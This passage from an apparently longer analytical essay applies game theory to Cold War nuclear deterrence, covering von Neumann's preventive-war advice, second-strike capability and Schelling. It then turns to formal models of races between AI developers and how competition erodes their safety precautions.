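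Jervis found a real case of such reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903. W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He listed three possibilities. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. He recommended building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. By Nicholson's own account, that was better for Britain than both building, since it would have saved the money. Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma if it preferred building alone to leaving things as they were, and in a stag hunt if it preferred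 the reverse, but Nicholson did not compare the two outcomes.

### How sure one side must be of the other

Racing in a stag hunt is not always a mistake, because holding back alone is the worst result. What matters is how likely the rival is to hold back. Let *b* be what a side gains by holding back rather than racing when its rival holds back, and let *a* be what it loses by holding back rather than racing when its rival races. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, restraint pays when *q* × *b* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *a*, which means

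*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In the forum post's model with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, *b* is 0 − (−10) = 10 and *a* is −18 − (−26) = 8. Restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to hold back. With a 12 per cent risk, *b* falls to 2 and *a* rises to 8.8, so the rival must be more than 81 per cent likely to hold back. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but restraint requires far more trust in the second.

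An action is *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this as a way to predict which of two equilibria players will reach. Restraint is risk-dominant when the required confidence is below 50 per cent. In this example, restraint is risk-dominant at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but racing is risk-dominant at 12 per cent.

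The post is right that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that races alone does not lose to its rival. But fear of losing does mean that a side must be more confident of its rival's restraint before restraint is its own better choice. If losing is worth −30 instead of −10, the required confidence at a 20 per cent risk rises from 44 to 62 per cent, and racing becomes risk-dominant.

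Jervis reached a similar conclusion about states in general. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that can't survive it may have to act at the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents thought the United States had enough margin to let Russia take a temporary lead and supporters thought a Russian lead would be catastrophic.

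Risk dominance is an unreliable guide to what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. In the two versions where cooperation was risk-dominant, most people were cooperating by the eighth round. In the other versions, the share cooperating in that round ranged from zero to 100% across sessions. In their own experiment, only a minority chose the risk-dominant action in some games. The required confidence was more informative, as more people cooperated when they needed to be less sure of their partner.

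Talking beforehand helps more in some stag hunts than in others. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that play settled on the worse equilibrium when players could not communicate and moved towards the better one when they could exchange non-binding messages. How well this worked depended on the payoffs, as the game theorist Robert Aumann had argued it would. He reasoned that an agreement is fragile if each player wants the other to keep it whatever he intends to do himself. The AI game with a 20 per cent risk has this weakness. A government that secretly plans to race expects −10 if its rival holds back and −18 if its rival races, so it has reason to promise restraint, and its rival learns little from the promise.

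## Cold War deterrence: from striking first to surviving a strike

In a stag hunt, fear may lead a side to race if it doubts its rival's restraint. Nuclear weapons made that fear worse, because a surprise attack might destroy a side's weapons before that side could use them. Von Neumann thought the United States should strike the Soviet Union first. The strategists who followed him tried instead to make a first strike pointless, mainly by protecting the weapons needed to retaliate.

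### What von Neumann said

The best-known remark attributed to von Neumann on the Soviet Union is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly went on to ask, if the answer was today at five o'clock, why not at one. Accounts disagree about the date. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book of that name, says that Life magazine quoted him in 1950. The Los Angeles Times (1992) printed a shorter version with no date. Others trace the remark to an article that Life published after his death.

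The confusion over the date arises because Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, wrote that von Neumann was making the remark in 1950, but Life published the article on 25 February 1957, 17 days after von Neumann died. Blair did not say who had heard the remark, so nobody can check the wording, but he explicitly described von Neumann as one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war. A *preventive* war is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a *pre-emptive* strike is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent.

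### The case for attacking early

In Blair's account, von Neumann reasoned that the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He thought world government was inevitable, and the sooner the better, but impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. After the defeat of Germany and Japan, he therefore urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had any.

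The advice depends on comparing a war now with a war later. Let *N* be the losses from attacking now, *L* the losses from a later war against a stronger enemy, and *p* the chance that the later war happens. Attacking now brings smaller losses on average if *N* is less than *p* × *L*. Blair also quotes von Neumann as saying that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but when", which amounts to setting *p* at 1. But the argument can hold with a much lower *p*. If a war now would bring losses of 10 and a later one 100, it favours attacking now whenever the chance of the later war is above 10 per cent. With so low a threshold, the reasoning is dangerous because it recommends attacking almost any hostile power that is catching up.

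By 1950 part of the argument was out of date because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949. An attack could no longer prevent it from getting one. The United States could only exploit its larger arsenal, an advantage that lasted longer than von Neumann's urgency suggests. According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* (Field, 2014), American intelligence believed as late as September 1961 that the Soviets had four working intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about ten times as many.

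Distrust of the Soviet Union does not by itself justify an attack either. The American strategy paper *NSC 68* (1950) described the Soviet Union as driven by a "new fanatic faith" and seeking to rule the rest of the world, yet it rejected preventive war, as Field notes. A government that would break any promise may still hold back from attacking if it expects to lose its cities in retaliation. Von Neumann's argument holds only if Soviet leaders would have attacked even when they expected that loss, and Blair's account does not show why von Neumann thought they would.

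The attack would also have had to end the Soviet weapons program permanently. Bombs could have wrecked Soviet laboratories, but Soviet physicists would still have known how to build the weapon. The United States would have had to occupy an enormous country or attack again whenever it rebuilt. The comparison of *N* with *p* × *L* also leaves out deaths on the other side unless the American payoffs include concern for them. By 1961, the full American plan for a pre-emptive strike called for 3,423 nuclear weapons. Planners expected these to kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China, not counting deaths from fallout or in Eastern Europe.

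Many people outside science agreed with von Neumann. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for action against the Soviet Union in a 1948 speech. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, wanted the United States to become the first "aggressor for peace". In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war. President Eisenhower refused, and that autumn approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. In a Gallup poll of September 1954, only 13 per cent agreed that the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage.

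### Did the theory imply the advice?

Field believes that von Neumann's advice followed from game theory. In Field's view, von Neumann saw the two powers in a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the dominant strategy, so a rational government had to attack at once. Neither government attacked, so Field concludes that the theory's assumptions about people are wrong and that deterrence works "because we are human, not because we are entirely rational".

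Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field has no good evidence for this reading. Field calls it "indisputable" that von Neumann saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, but Poundstone, whose book Field relies on, thought it unlikely that anyone explicitly saw it that way around 1950 and considered a zero-sum game more plausible. A zero-sum game would fit the advice, because a player who counts every Soviet loss as an American gain sees no common interest in peace. But this is also a guess, since Blair does not connect the advice with any particular game, and neither Field nor Zagare produces a calculation by von Neumann.

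Zagare also shows that the advice does not follow from a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a side gains nothing by attacking at one o'clock rather than five. Even if one side moves first and the other sees its move, both still attack and get the same payoffs as when they move simultaneously.

The usual table also leaves out retaliation. Zagare adds a step in which, if only one side attacks, the other can decide whether to hit back. He keeps the ranking of the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for winning, 3 for peace, 2 for war and 1 for losing. Suppose A attacks while B waits. B can accept defeat and get 1, or retaliate and get 2, so it retaliates. A therefore gets 2 by attacking, when it would have got 3 by waiting. Peace is now an equilibrium, with both sides waiting and ready to hit back, but a mutual attack is still an equilibrium too. Both pass Reinhard Selten's stricter test, *subgame perfection*,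 which rules out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out.

Field doubts that a rational victim would hit back. He imagines an American submarine commander after a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Firing the commander's 16 missiles would kill 30 million people and save nobody. Field argues that a rational commander would not fire, and that a rational enemy who foresees this will not be deterred. Zagare answers that this example changes the game's payoffs. A victim who would rather lose than fight on has the preferences of a player in chicken, where striking first does benefit the attacker. Field's argument combines the prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the dominant strategy, with chicken, in which retaliating is pointless.

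Zagare's logic is stronger, but he derives peace from the assumption that a victim prefers retaliation to defeat, and no theorem can establish whether a government with its cities in ruins would. Much of the disagreement is over the word "rational". Field reserves it for people who care about their own survival and material goods. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, payoffs may include a wish for revenge, so a leader who retaliates out of anger can be rational. Von Neumann based his advice on two forecasts, that war would come and that America's position would get worse. Both came from his view of the Soviet Union, and someone who used the same theory but held a different view could have chosen to wait.

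### Von Neumann and mutual assured destruction

Von Neumann recommended attacking the enemy before it could reply. This was nearly the opposite of mutual assured destruction (MAD), which popular accounts sometimes credit to him. Under that doctrine, neither side will attack if each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD took shape after his death, under Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. McNamara and President Kennedy decided it was enough if the United States could still destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a Soviet first strike. The strategist Donald Brennan coined the full name in 1962, choosing the acronym to mock the idea.

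Von Neumann helped build the weapons on which the doctrine depends. He worked on the calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 he directed study groups on the hardest problems of the intercontinental missile. But he does not seem to have expected such weapons to keep the peace. Near the end of his life, according to Field, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam that he was "absolutely certain" a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it.

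### How retaliation changes the game

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with great force after an enemy attacks. In this example, with invented payoffs, both sides have it. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets −2 because its victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both strike at once, each gets −4.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
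| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt, with peace and mutual attack as its two equilibria, and A's choice depends on the probability *q* that B will strike. By waiting, A expects −5*q*. By striking, it expects

−2(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = −2 − 2*q*.

Striking is better when −2 − 2*q* is greater than −5*q*, which means that 3*q* is greater than 2, or

*q* > 2/3.

A government with these payoffs can therefore fear its rival greatly and still wait. The danger comes from the gap between −5 and −4, which is the extra loss from letting the enemy strike first. Zagare's game has no such gap, because war is equally bad whoever starts it. Once retaliation is certain in that game, waiting is never worse than attacking.

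Suppose instead that the victim cannot retaliate, so the attacker ends with 1 rather than −2 because it has eliminated its rival with little damage to itself. Striking then brings 1 rather than 0 if the other side waits, and −4 rather than −5 if the other side strikes too. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which striking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so both strike and get −4.

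Most real cases lie in between. If the victim retaliates with probability *r*, a lone attacker expects (1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 1 − 3*r*. By the same comparison as before, a side strikes once it puts the chance that the other will attack above (3*r* − 1)/(3*r*).

| Chance of retaliation | Expected payoff of striking alone | A side strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2 | 67% |
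| 80% | −1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 33% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 17% |
| Below 33% | Above 0 | It strikes in any case |

One side's weakness can also hurt its rival. Suppose A's weapons are vulnerable and B's are not. B can now gain 1 by striking alone, so striking is its dominant strategy. A foresees this and strikes too, because −4 is better than −5. B ends with −4 instead of the 0 it would have had if A's weapons had been safe. Field reports that Schelling and others warned of this in the early 1960s, when American planners were considering *counterforce*, the policy of aiming at Soviet missiles and bases instead of cities. The more easily the United States could disarm the Soviet Union, the more reason Soviet leaders had to fire first. In 1962 Kennedy and McNamara limited the land-based missile force to 1,054, although the Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000. McNamara was motivated partly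 by strategic theory and partly by a wish to hold down the Air Force's demands for weapons.

### Wohlstetter on vulnerable weapons

From the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, questioned whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), he argued that a country with nuclear weapons could retaliate only if its forces survived the attack, received their orders, reached enemy territory and got through the defences.

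The probabilities of meeting these requirements multiply. A bomber force with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the four has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all, which puts it near the bottom of the table. This calculation is too pessimistic if each aircraft faces the risks separately, because a few would probably get through. It is more realistic for failures that would stop the whole force, such as the loss of the headquarters that gives the order.

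Strategists argued over whether to shelter the bombers underground, spread them over more bases or buy more of them. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, dismissed the problem because he trusted secret reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union to give him time to get his aircraft into the air. But a force that has to take off on warning to survive may start a war because of a false alarm.

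The Navy had a better answer in the Polaris submarine, which first went to sea with its missiles in 1960. An enemy could hardly find it, so its crew could wait for certain news of an attack before firing. In the example, this makes retaliation more likely and narrows the gap between −5 and −4. If the payoff for being struck first were −4.2 instead of −5, a side would strike only if it put the chance of attack above 91 per cent. The early Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet missiles and could do little except hit cities. This helped deterrence, because a weapon that cannot disarm the enemy gives him no reason to fire first. Other deterrent threats, such as a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, also depend on whether the means of carrying them out would survive an attack.

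### Schelling on the fear of surprise

The American economist Thomas Schelling, who spent 1959 at RAND, asked how two sides that both want peace might still fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he thinks the householder will. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

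Weapons that can survive a first strike weaken this spiral. Suppose retaliation is only 40 per cent likely, so that each side strikes if it puts the chance of attack above 17 per cent. A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B wants war, which is too low for A to strike. Then A holds a military exercise and sees a separate 10 per cent chance that B has mistaken it for preparations for an attack and will strike in fear. The combined chance is 19 per cent, so A strikes, although B may have wanted peace and understood the exercise. If retaliation were certain, A's limit would be 67 per cent, far above the 19 per cent chance of attack.

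Assurances do little to calm such fears. Time's *The First Blow?* reports that when a congressman asked Defense Secretary Neil McElroy whether it was still policy not to strike first, he answered, "Our policy is that we will not attack first," but would not promise that this would always be true. Even without that qualification, a Soviet analyst could not have relied on the answer, since a government planning an attack would have said the same. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of the book, reproduces a paradox that Schelling took from the physicist Leo Szilard. A country with no plans to attack might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that no attack is planned.

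### Making a threat believable

Even if its weapons survive, a country must persuade its enemy that it would use them. Schelling's general answer was to give up the freedom to back down, as a player can do to win a game of chicken. American war plans of the early 1960s were somewhat like this. Field writes that a shooting incident in Berlin would have been enough to set off massive retaliation, and that generals resisted more flexible plans partly because they feared flexibility would weaken deterrence. But a plan nobody can stop is as dangerous after a false alarm as after a real attack.

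In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that it does not always help to seem "fully rational, cool headed, and in control of one's country". An enemy who thinks a leader might retaliate in a rage has more reason to be careful. Zagare objects that Schelling needs the same leaders to be rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others, and a theory that can switch between the two can explain any outcome.

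But the table suggests that deterrence can work without anybody being irrational, as long as the attacker is unsure whether the other side will retaliate. With the payoffs above, an attacker is worse off than at peace if the chance of retaliation is more than one in three. If retaliation would leave it with −99 instead of −2, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. Soviet leaders could therefore be deterred without being certain that Field's submarine commander would fire. Zagare's earlier work with Marc Kilgour supports this, finding that peace can still be an equilibrium when the players do not know each other's preferences.

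Deterring an attack on an ally is harder than deterring an attack on the country itself. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the American garrison had supplies for only 18 days and no hope of stopping the Soviet army. A deliberate nuclear war to save the city would have been a disaster for the United States too. Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government that would never choose war takes a step that could lead to war by accident or loss of control.

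For example, suppose that war would mean a loss of 100 for each side, and that losing the dispute over Berlin would mean a loss of 4 for the West and 2 for the Soviet Union. The West would be foolish to choose war and lose 100 to save 4, so nobody should believe a threat to do so. But if troop movements create a 3 per cent risk of war, each side loses only 3 on average. The West would accept that to save 4, but the Soviet Union would not accept it to save 2. If both know these numbers, the Soviet Union gives way. If each thinks it cares more than the other, both keep raising the risk, which may eventually lead to war.

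Such advice alarmed some of Schelling's contemporaries. Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, wrote that it would be "dangerous" if it influenced policy. Zagare cites statistical studies of international crises that cast doubt on Schelling's bargaining tactics, and Jervis's observation that the superpowers did not behave like reckless teenagers. In Vietnam, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and friend of Schelling's, used Schelling's ideas to plan a bombing campaign that would gradually increase pressure on the North. Field says the two men could not work out what they wanted North Vietnam to do or how bombing would make it comply. The campaign failed, and if anything it hardened North Vietnamese resolve. Its failure counts against threats meant to force an enemy to act, which require more of him than threats meant to deter an attack.

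### Did deterrence prevent a nuclear war?

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless there was massive disarmament. The war that he and von Neumann expected did not happen in the decades that followed. Second-strike capability may explain why, since each side expected to lose more from attacking than from waiting.

Critics can point to times when the United States refrained from a nuclear attack although the Soviet Union could do little to retaliate. The Soviets had no atomic bomb until 1949. In 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a first strike on the small Soviet missile force, but officials rejected it even as a contingency. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, where its opponents on the battlefield had none. Field attributes this restraint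 to a taboo on nuclear weapons and an inhibition against unprovoked attack that he thinks is partly biological. He compares it with the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War. Officials who took part in crisis games were similarly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Deterrence may still explain American restraint over Berlin. Kaysen estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die, and he warned that a handful of high-yield weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago, so four missiles may have been enough to deter. A defender of deterrence can also argue that the Soviet army's ability to overrun Western Europe in the late 1940s was a threat of retaliation. Poison gas is a poor example for Field because both sides had stocks of it and could have retaliated with it. Korea is his best case because a threat from the other side explains American restraint less well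 there than in Berlin, although fear that the Soviet Union might enter the war may have played some part.

The peace may also have had nothing to do with deterrence. Zagare accepts that this is true if neither government wanted to overturn the existing order, and he leaves open whether either did. This is hard to settle from the historical record, because a government that never meant to attack behaves the same way as one deterred by the enemy's missiles.

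Luck may have helped as well. The two powers came close to war in 1962, over Cuba, and again in 1983. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one was 67 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it was 45 per cent, and at 5 per cent it was 13 per cent. Four decades of peace are good evidence against a risk of 5 per cent or more, but weak evidence on whether it was 1 per cent or 2. If the risk stayed at 2 per cent a year, war would be 87 per cent likely within a century, and von Neumann's "not whether but when" could still prove right. That would support his remedy only if an attack in 1950 would have ended the risk for good, and if no less drastic measure, such as putting missiles in submarines, could have reduced it.

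## How a race lowers safety

Racing to build advanced AI may itself be dangerous, because a hurried developer may finish a system before making it safe. A nuclear arsenal, by contrast, can sit unused for decades, so deterrence only has to stop governments from firing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of a race to build advanced AI. A journal version followed in 2016, and economists still use the model as a starting point.

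### A leader and a follower

Each team in the model has a capability, a number that represents its skill and resources. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no direct effect on the risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

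In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. They call *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster. They leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

A team need not hate its rival to have high enmity. Because the scale puts disaster at 0 and winning at 1,

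*e* = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

The forum post's earlier values of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for catastrophe give an *e* of 20/100, or 0.2. If catastrophe were worth −190, *e* would be 0.1. A team that fears catastrophe more therefore has lower enmity, even if it feels the same about its rival.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning would bring it slightly less than *s* − *d*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

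*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it picks the highest safety level at which the follower stays behind. That level is *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and its payoff would be just under 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

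The follower never wins here, but it keeps the leader's safety down. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the follower's safety level as (1 − *e*) × *d*/*e*, which is 0.2 in the first example. At that level the follower's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

The formula implies that a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful, since it lowers *e*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the risk deters nobody, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. The risk can cancel out only if it is the same whether a player deploys or waits. A developer that can lower the risk through its own precautions has more reason to do so the worse the catastrophe would be.

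### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors then let chance assign each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that teams differ a lot in skill compared with what they can gain by skipping precautions. They compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, with races in which each team knows only its own and races in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

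| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. A team that cuts its precautions suffers for it only if it wins. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team wins half the time in a race of two and a fifth of the time in a race of five, so a team in the larger race has less to lose by cutting precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. Only weak teams cut precautions in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

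Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, however strong both are. When µ is high, a close second is more likely than a field of weak teams. In the last row of the table, knowing more lowers the risk instead. Skill counts for little there, so a team that cannot see its rival's capability usually cuts corners, whereas a leader that can see it is well ahead takes more care.

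Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams might share information when capability and enmity are low and keep it secret otherwise, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other over time, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep pacing.

### When the better team can lose

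In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu and his co-authors let luck play a part. If one team's score is higher by *g*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *d*/*e*, so the older model is a special case.

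Whether open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy depends on how much luck affects the race. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, openness is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. In a close race between teams that can see each other's capabilities, each skimps on safety because a little extra speed may settle the result. If luck matters more, extra speed is less likely to decide the race, and both teams quickly become more careful. Teams that cannot see each other's capabilities respond more slowly to the increase in luck, because the risk comes mostly from teams that know they are weak and fear being behind.

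Luck also makes the follower's precautions matter directly, because the follower sometimes wins and may have taken fewer precautions than the leader. But followers do not always take such risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to control it. In this model, a follower holds back unless it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderate or the follower is not very capable.

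Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much further effort would help, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily to build one sooner, and it went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and others still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was unlikely.

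Their examples for information are less convincing. The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles in the late 1950s but kept the true number secret. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, as the model predicts for a state that thinks itself weak. But the danger there was a larger arsenal, whereas the model concerns accidents caused by skimping on precautions. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, their example of secrecy that avoided a race, may also have failed to provoke rivals for reasons unrelated to how close they were in capability.

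They show more firmly that believing in rapid, certain progress can itself be dangerous. If developers overestimate *m*, they give up safety for an advantage that luck may cancel.

### Why companies may race for a prize not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that must each divide limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

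They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a company only while the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize, but companies race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The cautious government in the earlier example raced for the same reason once its rival was sure to race. The result could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. But other explanations fit their behaviour equally well, including a belief that the risk is small.

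Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but raises the risk when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore raise that risk in an industry of two or three developers and lower it in a crowded one.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

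A company that slows down alone may lose the prize. It also bears all the losses from its delay, while its rivals enjoy part of the extra safety. Gan tries to measure these two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint dated November 2026.

Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent of the computing power, and the rest serves customers. More capable models and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three.

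Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as *cumulative hazard*. A total of 0.12 means an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 means 75 per cent. Each lab weighs how much a month's delay would reduce this total against what the lab would lose by waiting.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them gains a month. Getting its money earlier is worth 0.25 per cent of the lab's expected payoff, at an interest rate of 3 per cent a year. The head start also multiplies its odds of winning the prize against each rival by about 1.08. With three labs and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value, better odds are worth another 2.5 per cent. The month is therefore worth 2.75 per cent to the lab, which counts only a third of the hazard it adds because the other two labs bear the rest. So the lab slows down only where another month would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825.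 Written out, this hurdle is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly interest rate, κ the value of a head start (0.075) and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A rule that sets the same pace for everyone has a hurdle of only *r*, or 0.0025. It counts all the hazard, and one of the labs will win the prize whatever the pace. The difference between the two hurdles is 0.08. The prize accounts for 0.075 of it and the shared hazard for 0.005.

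Gan then works out what the labs would do if either effect disappeared.

| Case | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 0.0275 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not help to win the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
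| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the prize for speed is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the total. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the prize lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 27 points, or 39 per cent of the total. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. When a lab ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, counts three times as much.

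These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets κ to produce that result, so the prize explains whatever the interest rate and the shared hazard do not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the prize explains 69 per cent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 44 per cent on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because the labs would want to go faster even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

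Gan's model also leaves out income from customers, which affects its results. With four or five labs instead of three, the labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. That leaves no computing power for customers, which no company that depends on revenue could accept. The common rule is just as extreme, since it almost stops research. If the rule may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 per cent.

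Gan is less hopeful about a company that slows down alone than Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, who expect its competitors to slow down too if its commitment is credible. In Gan's baseline, when one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 57 per cent, so the lab achieves only 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

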